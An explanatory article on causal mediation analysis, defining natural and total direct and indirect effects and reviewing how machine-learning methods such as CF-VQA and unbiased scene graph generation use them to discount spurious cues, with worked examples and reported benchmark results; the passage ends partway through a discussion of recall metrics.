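# Direct and indirect effects as weights on the input features of neural networks

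## Direct effects, indirect effects and what they mean in a neural network

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for splitting the effect of one variable on another into a direct part and an indirect part, which passes through a third variable called the mediator. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to study how a treatment known to work produces its effect. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used it to decide which input features a neural network should rely on and which it should discount. Once they have separated the two effects, they can subtract one, train on it or report it.

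Standard training adjusts a network until its average error on labeled examples is small, and any feature that helps to predict the label will serve. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023), a survey of causal methods in the field, gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises in photographs. Most of the sea turtles have blue water behind them, so a network can get most of the labels right from the background. A marine biologist would go by the feet or the shell. A network that relies on the background will probably do badly on a sea turtle photographed on a beach.

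The shell is a core cue, part of what makes the animal a turtle. The blue water is a spurious cue, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The main cue is whatever feature or path of influence the designer wants the prediction to rest on. This is usually the core cue, but the choice is the designer's. Liu and colleagues put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks for roughly this reason, and add that in work on fairness the preferred features need not be causal in the usual sense.

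Designers often can't delete a spurious feature, because the same feature can also be useful. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) studies visual question answering, where a network receives an image and a question about it and has to pick an answer. When asked what color the bananas are, such a network may answer "yellow" whatever the image shows, because most bananas in its training data were yellow. The question causes this bias, but it also narrows the candidate answers to colors, and there is no task without it. The designer therefore wants to keep one route from the question to the answer and discount another, and mediation analysis provides definitions for such routes.

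### Causal models and a patient in two states at once

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. A causal graph draws the same information with arrows from causes to effects. The standard example comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that the computer scientist Judea Pearl first published in 2001. A drug treats a disease but causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Write X for the drug, M for the amount of aspirin and Y for recovery. The equations are then

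M = f(X, background factors)

Y = g(X, M, background factors)

and the graph has three arrows: X → Y, X → M and M → Y. Aspirin is the mediator, since part of the drug's effect on recovery passes through it.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting X to 1 means giving everyone the drug, regardless of what would otherwise have determined who took it. This differs from observing the people who happened to take it, who may have been sicker to begin with. M(x) is the amount of aspirin a given patient takes after an intervention sets the drug to x, and Y(x, m) is the patient's recovery when the drug is at x and the aspirin at m. The ordinary outcome under treatment is Y(x, M(x)), where the patient gets the drug and takes whatever amount of aspirin results.

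All effects are measured against a reference value x*, which stands for "no treatment", here the absence of the drug. Everything else depends on the expression Y(x, M(x*)), the recovery of a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. The drug is set to x in Y and to x* in M. No patient can be in that state, and Pearl, crediting the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, notes that measuring it would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment. Randomizing them into two groups does not help, because nobody can see how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment.

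### The five effects

Robins and Greenland described the natural direct and indirect effects in 1992, calling them "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl restated them in 2001 using structural equations and graphs. This gave the indirect effect a precise meaning in nonlinear models, where the older method of multiplying coefficients along a path fails.

A made-up model shows how the definitions work. Let Y = x + 2m, let the mediator be M = x, and let x go from a reference value of 0 to 1. With both x and the mediator at their reference values, Y(0, M(0)) = 0. Changing only x gives Y(1, M(0)) = 1, changing only the mediator gives Y(0, M(1)) = 2, and changing both gives Y(1, M(1)) = 3. Every effect is a difference between two of these values of Y.

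| Effect | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) | 3 − 2 = 1 |

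In the drug example, a normal trial measures the total effect, which is recovery with the drug and the aspirin habits that come with it, minus recovery without the drug. The NDE is the change in recovery when the patient starts the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he or she would without it. The NIE is the change when the patient stays off the drug but takes as much aspirin as he or she would under treatment. The TIE is the effect of the same change in aspirin in a patient who is on the drug. The TDE is the difference between recovery with and without the drug when the patient takes the treated amount of aspirin in both cases.

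There are two direct effects and two indirect effects because the comparison can start from either x* or x. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from x* to x equals the NDE of that change minus the NIE of the reverse change, from x to x*. The TIE is the negative of that reverse NIE, so TE = NDE + TIE always holds, and TE = TDE + NIE holds for the same reason. In the example, the NDE and TDE are both 1 and the NIE and TIE are both 2, so TE = NDE + NIE also holds, but only because the formula for Y has no term that depends on both x and m.

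The terms differ between fields. Epidemiologists still use "pure" and "total". For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the NDE the "pure natural direct effect" and the TDE the "total natural direct effect", and has a matching pair of terms for the indirect effects. Machine-learning papers mostly use the abbreviations in the table, and sometimes mix them up.

One more quantity looks like the NDE and is easy to confuse with it. The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a value m that the analyst picks, the same for everybody:

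CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

Pearl distinguishes the NDE from the CDE with the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The NDE holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero for this patient, so the drug does nothing and the NDE is zero. The CDE at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero, because the drug works when aspirin is fixed at that dose. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the NDE as the effect of X with the arrow from X to M switched off, and the CDE as the effect with the arrow from M to Y switched off. The CDE has no indirect counterpart, because an analyst can block the route through aspirin by fixing the aspirin, but the direct route has no variable to fix.

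Some epidemiologists think that natural effects are of little practical use. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* contains the objection that a health authority could persuade every woman to have a mammogram, which corresponds to a CDE, but could not make each woman follow the screening habits she would have had without the treatment. Pearl replies that some policies do act on an arrow in the causal diagram. If a manufacturer reformulates the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, it cuts the link from drug to aspirin, and the manufacturer can use the NDE to predict whether the new version will still work.

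The objection that Y(x, M(x*)) cannot be observed, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated, has much less force for neural networks. An engineer can run the network on the real input x and on the reference input x*, copy the mediator's value from the second run into the first, and read off Y(x, M(x*)). This works only when the mediator is inside the network, and in much of the literature it is not.

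### Two graphs for one network

Researchers apply these definitions to two graphs. The computation graph is the network's chain of calculations from input to output. Its mediator is an internal layer or branch, and every arrow is a function that the engineer can run. The feature graph describes how the input features influence one another in the world. In this graph, the mediator M is another input feature, and the arrow from X to M is not part of the network.

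The size of an effect depends on which graph is used. Suppose a bank's network scores loan applications from two inputs, education x and income m, and that the score is x + 2m, as in the example above. In the computation graph, raising x from 0 to 1 leaves m unchanged, so the total effect of education on the score is 1, all of it direct. In the world, education raises income. If it does so one for one, the feature graph contains the equation M = x, and the total effect of education is 3, two thirds of which passes through income. Reports of an effect of 1 and an effect of 3 can both be right about the same network, provided that each names its graph, but the second also depends on the assumption that M = x is true of the applicants.

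*Counterfactual VQA* is a clear example of direct and indirect paths in a computation graph. Niu and colleagues build a network with one branch that receives only the question, one that receives only the image and one that receives both. A final step fuses the three outputs into a score for each candidate answer. The joint branch, which they label "multi-modal knowledge", is the mediator. The question reaches the answer directly through its own branch and indirectly through the joint one.

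Their design also shows that "no treatment" is harder to define for a network than for a patient. A patient can go without a drug, but a network cannot process a missing image, so something has to take its place. Niu and colleagues substitute a learned constant for the output of any branch whose input is missing, which amounts to assuming that the branch would guess among all answers with equal probability. Others could use a blank image, an average image or random noise. This choice influences every effect, because x* appears in every row of the table above.

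Interpretability researchers use the same mathematics to locate the important components of a model rather than to reweight its input. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators, and measured how much of the effect of a gendered word in the prompt on the model's choice of pronoun passed through each one.

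### What it means to weight a feature

Engineers usually use "weights" to mean a network's learned parameters. Weighting a feature by its direct or indirect effect uses the word in a different sense, and the literature applies this idea in three ways.

A designer can correct the output at inference, when the trained network is in use. Niu and colleagues train the network on the biased data as they are, then compute the total effect for each candidate answer, subtract the natural direct effect of the question and pick the answer with the largest remainder, the TIE. In effect, the direct path gets a weight of zero and the rest keeps a weight of one. The correction does not change the parameters, so the designer can remove it if it makes the answers worse.

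The designer can also use the effect in the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For each training example, the designer computes the effect of the preferred path and adds a term to the loss that falls as this effect alone comes closer to predicting the correct label. *Counterfactual Attention Learning* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to train a network's attention maps, which mark the image regions to emphasize. This method does change the parameters, and the feature's weight is spread over the whole network, so no one can look it up afterwards as a single number.

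The designer can also leave the network unchanged and report the effect as a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) do this in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*. The score is meant for a human reader and does not itself improve predictions. A researcher can test a corrected output or a new training loss by measuring accuracy on data in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label. There is no such simple test for a score, which can accurately describe a network that relies on the wrong features.

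### Which path is the cue?

The definitions so far give no reason to prefer one path over the other. The survey by Liu and colleagues is useful here because it sorts existing work by the mediator's role.

In one group, the mediator carries the bias, so the researchers want the prediction to rest on the direct effect. Liu and colleagues place in this group, among others, *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020), which is about naming the relations between the objects in an image, and Zhang, Min and colleagues (2021), who predict a person's next action from video. In the opposite group, the mediator is the main cue and X is the spurious variable, so the indirect effect should count for more. This group includes *Counterfactual VQA*, *Counterfactual Attention Learning*, and work on object detection and action recognition. Singla and colleagues belong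 to neither group, because they use both effects to judge how much each feature matters. Liu and colleagues also mention several methods that set the mediator to zero and subtract the result from the original output. This difference equals the TIE only if the mediator would be zero at x*.

Liu and colleagues classify *Counterfactual VQA* inconsistently, listing it in the same paragraph among the works that treat the mediator as a bias and among those that treat it as the main cue. The second is clearly right, since the mediator in that paper is the joint knowledge from image and question, which the method is designed to keep. Liu and colleagues also misname the effects. They write that the second group uses the natural indirect effect (NIE), but Niu and colleagues define both the NIE and the total indirect effect (TIE) and choose the TIE. They also write that Tang and colleagues use the natural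 direct effect, whereas *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020), an earlier survey of that field, describes the method as a total direct effect, the prediction for the real scene minus the prediction for the same scene with the visual content wiped out. These errors would not matter in the additive example, but the fusion step in *Counterfactual VQA* is nonlinear, so the TIE and the NIE can differ there.

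The division between direct and indirect effects is real, though, and older than its use in machine learning. Pearl gives two examples. In a lawsuit over sex discrimination in hiring, the employer must not let sex directly affect the decision, but the court is not asked to judge an effect that runs through the applicants' qualifications. In the second example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis. The size of this indirect effect varies with marital status and many other factors. The direct effect is instead the stable biological relationship, and the one a scientist would want to apply to another population.

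Kaihua Tang, Yulei Niu and Hanwang Zhang co-wrote both 2020 papers, the one that keeps the direct effect and the one that subtracts it, so the papers don't come from rival schools. They drew different graphs for different tasks, and in each case they decided which path was the shortcut before computing any effect.

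## The view that the direct path is the shortcut and should be subtracted

In visual question answering, the case for subtracting the direct path is that a network can score well by relying on the question alone, even though the question doesn't show whether a banana is green or yellow. On VQA v1.0, an early benchmark, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of the questions about sport, and "yes" is right for about 90% of the questions that begin "Do you see a ...". The advantage gained from the question alone is the natural direct effect (NDE), which CF-VQA, the method of Niu and colleagues, subtracts to obtain the total indirect effect (TIE).

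### Three branches and a constant

CF-VQA has three branches, each of which scores every candidate answer. The question branch computes z_q from the question, the image branch computes z_v from the image, and the joint branch computes z_k from both. The joint branch is an ordinary question-answering network, and the other two are small classifiers added to it. A fusion function h combines the scores into h(z_q, z_v, z_k).

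Write c for the learned constant that stands in for a missing input. If the question and the image are both missing, the fused score is h(c, c, c). To isolate the question's direct path, Niu and colleagues keep z_q and set the other two scores to c. The effects are then

TE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(c, c, c)

NDE of the question = h(z_q, c, c) − h(c, c, c)

TIE = TE − NDE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

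and the network picks the answer with the largest TIE. Both z_v and z_k differ between the two terms of the TIE, so the remainder contains the image's own direct path as well as the joint path. The method treats only the question's direct path as bias.

Niu and colleagues tried two fusion functions. In both, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

HM (harmonic): h = log(Z / (1 + Z)), where Z = σ(z_q) · σ(z_v) · σ(z_k)

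SUM: h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

The training loss has three terms: one for the fused score, one for z_q alone and one for z_v alone. The joint branch has no term of its own, so it learns only through the fused score. When the question branch already predicts the right answer, the joint branch has little left to learn from that example, which is how the question branch is supposed to capture the bias.

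A fourth term sets c. Let p(a) be the probability of answer a according to the full fused scores, and p_q(a) its probability according to h(z_q, c, c). With N candidate answers, the term is

L = −(1/N) Σ p(a) log p_q(a)

and it updates nothing except c. Its purpose is to make the question-only distribution about as sharp as the full one. Without some such control the subtraction can become useless: under SUM, a very large c pushes h(z_q, c, c) toward 0 for every answer, and the ordinary prediction comes back.

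### The bananas in numbers

Suppose the image shows green bananas, the question asks for their color, the fusion is SUM, and c = 0. The branch scores below are made up.

| Answer | Question score | Image score | Joint score | Ordinary fused score | Fused score from the question alone | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.049 | 0 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.079 | −0.474 | 0.395 |

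Yellow has the highest ordinary score, by a small margin. But all the support for yellow comes from the question, so its score stays the same when the image and joint scores drop to c, and its TIE is 0. Green's score falls from −0.079 to −0.474 without the image, so its TIE is 0.395, the highest of the answers.

### When subtracting is the same as deleting

An engineer could have reached the same answer by deleting the question branch after training, since the image and joint scores add up to 2 for green and 0 for yellow. The counterfactual may therefore be unnecessary.

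With purely linear fusion, nobody does. If h is just the sum of the three scores, then

TIE = (z_q + z_v + z_k) − (z_q + c + c) = z_v + z_k − 2c

The question's score cancels and c is the same for every answer, so the TIE ranks the answers exactly as the network would with its question branch removed. Any difference between using the TIE and deleting the question branch must come from the nonlinear part of h, where the question and the other evidence interact.

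Niu and colleagues argue against deletion because they think it loses the question's "good" context along with its bias. They direct this criticism at RUBi and Learned-Mixin, two 2019 methods that train a question-only branch alongside the joint one and discard it at test time.

They also show that RUBi and Learned-Mixin are special cases of their framework. Neither method has an image-only branch, so the natural indirect effect (NIE) is h(c, z_k) − h(c, c). Because h(c, c) is the same for every answer and h rises with z_k, ranking answers by the NIE is the same as ranking them by the joint branch alone. Both methods therefore use the NIE without naming it, and the label that Liu and colleagues mistakenly give to CF-VQA fits these two earlier methods, which CF-VQA was meant to improve on. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022), another survey, correctly gives the CF-VQA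 quantity as the TIE, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it in words as the total effect minus the direct language effect.

Whether the TIE really keeps the good context depends on the fusion function. RUBi multiplies the joint score by a mask that it computes from the question:

h = z_k · σ(z_q), so TIE = (z_k − c) · σ(z_q)

The question still affects the answer here. We can add a third candidate, "fruit", to the example, with an image score of 0, a joint score of 1.6, and a question score of −5 because it isn't a color. The joint branch alone would select "fruit", since green scores only 1.5. With c = 0, RUBi's TIE is 0.93 for green and 0.01 for fruit. The mask has removed an answer of the wrong type, as Niu and colleagues promise.

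SUM does the opposite. Let s be the sum of the image and joint scores. With c = 0, the TIE is log σ(z_q + s) − log σ(z_q), which falls as z_q rises if s is positive. It is close to s for an answer that the question makes very unlikely, and close to 0 for one that the question makes very likely. The TIE is 1.57 for "fruit" and 0.395 for "green", so the network would answer a question about color with "fruit". This failure may be rare in practice, because the joint branch also receives the question and will probably give most such answers a low score. But the good context then comes from the joint branch, and the subtraction works against it.

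With HM, subtracting the direct path is close to deleting it. The HM formula expands to log σ(z_q) + log σ(z_v) + log σ(z_k) − log(1 + Z). The subtraction cancels log σ(z_q), so z_q remains only in log(1 + Z), which never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

For Learned-Mixin, the fusion is log σ(z_k) + g · log σ(z_q), where g is a weight that the network computes for each example. Up to a constant, the TIE is log σ(z_k) + (g − g₀) · log σ(z_q), where g₀ is the weight that would apply if the joint knowledge were missing. The question's support therefore helps an answer when g is above g₀ and hurts it when g is below. Niu and colleagues report that the right g₀ would raise accuracy by over 8 points, but their training procedure did not find it. They identified the best value from accuracy on the test set.

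### Results on two benchmarks

The main test is VQA-CP v2, a reshuffled dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A network that has memorized the usual answers does badly on it. VQA v2 is an ordinary benchmark with no such shift, and Niu and colleagues use it to check for overcorrection. UpDn and S-MRL are standard question-answering networks. The table gives the accuracies that Niu and colleagues report, in percent.

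| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA with HM | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 | 63.73 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA with SUM | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| S-MRL alone | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| S-MRL, RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| S-MRL, RUBi with the TIE | 54.69 | 89.90 | 32.39 | 42.01 | 60.53 |
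| S-MRL, CF-VQA with HM | 51.27 | 77.80 | 20.64 | 45.76 | 62.49 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA with SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

On UpDn, HM gains 10 points on the shifted data and loses nothing on the ordinary data, which is a strong result for a method that needs no new training examples. On S-MRL, SUM loses about 2 points on VQA v2. Several methods that generate extra training examples scored higher than CF-VQA on VQA-CP v2, up to 61.72. Niu and colleagues leave them out of the direct comparison because those methods change the biased training data, and the benchmark is meant to test models trained on that data.

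Niu and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction. In their own rerun, UpDn scored 37.69. Training it with the extra branches and HM, then testing the joint branch alone, raised the score to 47.97, and the subtraction raised it to 49.74. So about 85% of the improvement came from training rather than the subtraction. With SUM, the joint branch alone reached 47.29, and the subtraction added another 6.3 points.

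The comparison is cleaner in a simpler version of the network without the image-only branch, because deleting the question branch there leaves exactly the joint branch. Over three networks, the TIE scored 3.0 to 4.0 points higher than deletion with HM and 5.1 to 7.5 points higher with SUM. The larger gap with SUM fits the algebra, since HM is nearly linear in the relevant sense and SUM isn't. The one exception among the reported results is on VQA-CP v1, an older version of the dataset, where UpDn with HM and all three branches scored slightly lower with the TIE (55.16) than with the joint branch alone (55.75).

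The gains are also uneven. With SUM and the simpler version of UpDn, subtracting instead of deleting raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.00 to 91.15, but on "other" questions, which include the color of bananas, only from 44.51 to 45.02. This pattern looks more like the effect of SUM's penalty on whichever answer is likely from the question alone than the effect of preserved context, which should help mostly on "other" questions, where the network has thousands of possible answers to narrow down. When there are two plausible answers and the usual one in training is often wrong at test, the penalty helps even if the network makes no better use of the image.

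RUBi is the better test of the context claim because its TIE keeps the mask. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points overall and by 12 on number questions, but fell by about 1 on "other" questions. Niu and colleagues show individual cases where context helps. When a question offers a choice between "large" and "small", for example, RUBi tends to answer yes or no, and the corrected version picks a size. They also show failures, such as answering "vegetables" when the right answer is "peas".

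The constant c matters a great deal. Niu and colleagues compared their single shared value with two alternatives on S-MRL. One gave each answer a constant proportional to the answer's frequency in training, and the other let the network learn a separate constant for each answer without restriction.

| Constant | HM | SUM |
|---|---|---|
| One value for all answers | 51.27 | 55.05 |
| Training frequencies | 46.29 | 38.06 |
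| Free value for each answer | 31.27 | 27.52 |

The uncorrected network scores 38.46. Niu and colleagues write that both alternatives do worse than this baseline, but this is true in only three of the four cases, the exception being training frequencies with HM. Still, the same subtraction can raise the score by 17 points or lower it by 11, depending on the reference value used in place of a missing input.

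A designer may not know whether the data in use will resemble the training data. If it does, the question's direct effect is useful, and subtracting it can reduce accuracy. *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (2021) allows for both cases by training a model on the predictions of two teacher models. One teacher uses the total effect, for familiar data, and the other uses the indirect effect, for shifted data. This design treats the direct path as a shortcut only under some conditions, which seems to describe language bias more accurately than always treating it as one.

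### Bias from the image as well

CF-VQA does not subtract the image's direct path, although a network can also go wrong by naming whatever stands out in the picture. In *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) try to remove both the question shortcut and the image shortcut with a method called Possible Worlds VQA. They also add an unobserved cause to the graph, the experience of the people who wrote the questions and answers, which may influence both.

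Their fusion function multiplies the three branches together and also rewards agreement between pairs of them. Write Q, V and K for σ(z_q), σ(z_v) and σ(z_k). Then

h = log[(QVK)^α · (VK + QK + QV)] / (α + 1)

where α is a number that the researchers choose by trial. On VQA-CP v2 the method reached 59.06 with UpDn and 60.26 with S-MRL, about 5 points above CF-VQA with SUM in both cases. Nearly all of this came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 13.03 to 52.89 on UpDn and from 21.50 to 59.13 on S-MRL. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell by about 3 points. On VQA v2, UpDn lost about 1 point compared with CF-VQA and S-MRL gained 0.3.

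These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of image bias, because Vosoughi and colleagues give two formulas for the quantity they subtract. The first, h(z_q, z_v, c), keeps the image score in the subtracted term and so removes the image's direct effect along with the question's. The second, h(z_q, c, c), which they give as the rule for inference, is the CF-VQA rule and leaves the image's direct effect in the answer. If the experiments used the second formula, the new fusion function is the likelier explanation for the improvement.

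### Gender in depression detection

Researchers have applied the same method to tasks where the shortcut is a personal characteristic. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study networks that detect depression from recorded interviews. In their training data, 38% of the 63 women and 24% of the 79 men had depression, so a network can raise its score by diagnosing depression more readily in women.

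In this design, gender plays the role that the question plays in CF-VQA, and the voice plays the role of the image. One small network predicts depression from gender alone, and a larger one uses both gender and voice. SUM fusion combines their outputs, a learned parameter stands in for missing input, and the prediction is the total indirect effect (TIE). The method removes only the direct path from gender, so gender still affects the prediction through the joint path, as the question does in CF-VQA.

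The test set has 24 women and 23 men, and 7 of each have depression. Hu and colleagues tried two voice networks, called STA and NetVLAD after their main components. Disparate impact in the table is the rate at which the network diagnoses depression in women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | F1, men | F1, women | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
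| STA | No correction | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.644 | 2.635 |
| STA | Balanced subsample | 0.660 | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.958 |
| STA | TIE | 0.702 | 0.654 | 0.631 | 0.719 |
| NetVLAD | No correction | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.772 | 1.917 |
| NetVLAD | Balanced subsample | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.698 | 0.839 |
| NetVLAD | TIE | 0.830 | 0.808 | 0.798 | 0.745 |

(F1 is a measure that combines how many cases a network finds with how many of its diagnoses are right.)

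The accuracy gains are tiny. In a group of 47, a rise from 0.681 to 0.702 is one more correct diagnosis, as is a rise from 0.809 to 0.830. Disparate impact changed much more, but it went past equality. The STA network diagnosed women 2.6 times as often as men before the correction, and men about 1.4 times as often as women afterward. This is closer to equality, though training on a balanced subsample came closer still, with some loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that detection improved for both genders, but with STA the F1 score for women fell.

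The causal subtraction also does less here than in question answering. Gender has only two values in this dataset, whereas a question can take countless forms, so the subtracted term is the same for all women and the same for all men. At inference, the subtraction therefore only moves the cutoff for a diagnosis by one fixed amount for women and another for men. Hu and colleagues criticize an earlier method, which sets a separate cutoff for each gender, for correcting the outputs while leaving the biased features in place. Their training procedure differs from that method because it includes the gender-only network, but they don't report how the jointly trained network performs without the subtraction.

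### Multimodal language models

CF-VQA needs a separate branch for each shortcut, and a large pretrained model that accepts both images and text lacks these branches. Researchers can instead run the whole model on an altered input. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) does this for sarcasm detection and sentiment analysis in social media posts. In its sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appear with the label "sarcastic", and a model can learn to predict sarcasm from them regardless of what the post means.

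Their method first tries to remove everything meaningful from a post and keep the rest. A language model picks out the key words, and a placeholder replaces them. For the picture, the model's attention scores mark the important regions, and the method masks those. The model then makes three predictions: p₀ from the original post, p_t from the leftover text alone and p_i from the leftover image alone. The corrected prediction is

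p₀ − α · p_i − β · p_t

Taken literally, the definitions of the effects set α and β to 1, but Wu and colleagues search for the values between 0 and 1 that work best on validation data. For models without task-specific training, the best weights were between about 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy was lower near 1, probably because the leftovers still contain some real signal. The tuned correction therefore subtracts only part of the shortcut.

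The improvements are small but fairly consistent. On sarcasm detection, the subtraction raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from 86.74 to 87.68 and that of the smaller InternVL2.5 from 85.76 to 86.34, averaged over five runs. On sentiment analysis, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 69.79 to 71.46, but its average F1 score over the three sentiment classes fell from 61.15 to 60.68. These gains are much smaller than the 10 points or more on VQA-CP v2. The sarcasm test uses its dataset's standard split, which lacks the deliberate shift in answers that gives CF-VQA so much to correct on VQA-CP v2.

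The best version trains two extra copies of the model, one for image bias and one for text bias, to give the wrong label when the input contains only leftovers. A separate network, the router, selects which copies to use for each post, and the method adds their outputs to the main prediction instead of subtracting anything. With Qwen2-VL, this version scored 88.42 on sarcasm. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown, though, the router sent 92.7% of the test posts to the main model with no correction, so any benefit from the extra copies has to come from the other 7.3%.

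This approach depends on separating meaningful content from leftovers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction step makes mistakes. In one of their examples, a sincere post puts the words "extra", "too much" and "enough" in quotation marks. The method masks these words, which under its own rule makes them the key content. Yet Wu and colleagues describe them as the spurious cue, because quoted words of this kind often accompany sarcasm online. The correction did raise the probability of the right label from 0.47 to 0.72, but if the quoted words were the problem, the method had misclassified them as key content.

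*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (2025) applies the idea inside the model to reduce hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the picture. It perturbs the image and takes the resulting shift in the model's internal representations as the direct effect of vision. For text, it collects the shifts caused by captions with deliberate errors and extracts their main common direction. A third measure covers what vision adds to the text. Here a large "direct effect" counts as a good sign, since it suggests that the image contributes something the text lacks. So even within this one method, calling a path "direct" doesn't mean it is a shortcut.

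Wu and colleagues reverse the labels. Their graph makes the spurious context the mediator, so they want to keep the direct effect, which they call the NDE. Their subtraction is closer to a total direct effect (TDE), because it compares the full post with a version that keeps the spurious context but removes the meaning. Niu and colleagues subtract a direct effect and Wu and colleagues subtract a mediator's contribution, but both take the prediction from the full input and remove what the model would have predicted from the suspect part alone.

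## The view that the mediator carries the bias and the direct path is the cue

Earlier work on scene graphs also treated the context as the mediator and the direct effect as the answer, as Wu and colleagues do. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as a dog standing on a surfboard. For each pair of objects, a network predicts a relation from a fixed list. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* is about these networks predicting "on", "near" or "has" for far too many pairs.

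The names of the objects predict the relation well. On Visual Genome, the usual dataset for this task, a predictor that used only the classes of the detected objects recovered 30.1% of the annotated relations in its top 100 guesses per image. The best networks of the time were only 1.1 to 1.5 points better. Some of this is legitimate, since the names rule out some relations, such as an apple wearing a hat. But annotators often write "on" without specifying whether a dog is standing, sitting or lying, and a network trained on their annotations does the same. MOTIFS, one of the leading networks, recovered no test examples of "parked on" or "laying on".

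### Masking the objects but keeping their names

In the causal graph, X is the visual features of the two objects, the mediator M is the pair of labels that the network infers from those features, and Y is the score for each relation. The features affect the score directly (for example, a dog's straight legs are evidence for "standing on") and indirectly through the labels. A third branch uses the image region that covers both objects. Training adds a separate loss term for each branch to the usual loss, which keeps the labels from dominating.

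The correction comes after training. The network first runs as usual, extracting the features x, inferring the labels M(x) and computing the score Y(x, M(x)). For a second run, the engineer replaces the features with x*, their average over the training set, but keeps the labels from the first run, which would otherwise change with the features. The picture region also stays the same. The second score, Y(x*, M(x)), is what a relation gets from the words "dog" and "surfboard" and the surroundings, without the features of this particular dog and surfboard. The final score is the difference, Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)), called the total direct effect (TDE).

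Suppose the picture shows a man riding a horse, and the network adds a visual score to a label score. This example uses made-up numbers and omits the region's score because that score is the same in both runs.

| Relation | Visual score | Label score | Ordinary total | Visual score of average features | Total with features masked | TDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
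| Riding | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

"On" has the highest score in the ordinary prediction, but its score would be almost as high if the man and the horse were hidden from the network. "Riding" loses half its score when they are hidden, and it has the larger TDE.

The natural direct effect (NDE) would instead hold the labels at M(x*), the labels the network infers from an average feature vector. In the table this makes no difference, because the label scores cancel either way. It does matter when labels and features interact, for example if the labels multiply the visual score instead of adding to it. Suppose the factor for "riding" is 0.9 with the labels "man" and "horse" but 0.1 with average labels, and the factor for "on" is always 0.95. The TDE is 1.53 for "riding" and 0.19 for "on", while the NDE is 0.17 for "riding" and 0.19 for "on". The NDE selects the wrong relation because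 it leaves out the fact that people ride horses. The researchers' general rule is to measure the effect of interest under the actual circumstances, which means using the TDE for a direct effect and the total indirect effect (TIE) for an indirect one.

### Gains in mean recall, losses in ordinary recall

Visual Genome has 108,000 images, and the standard version of the task uses its 150 most frequent object classes and 50 most frequent relations. In the first of three increasingly difficult tasks, the network receives the true boxes around the objects and their true labels. In the second it receives only the boxes, and in the third it has to find the objects itself.

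Recall@100 is the share of annotated relations that appear among the network's top 100 guesses for an image. Because "on" and "has" make up so many of the annotations, a network can score well by getting only those right. Mean recall avoids this by computing recall for each relation separately and then averaging.

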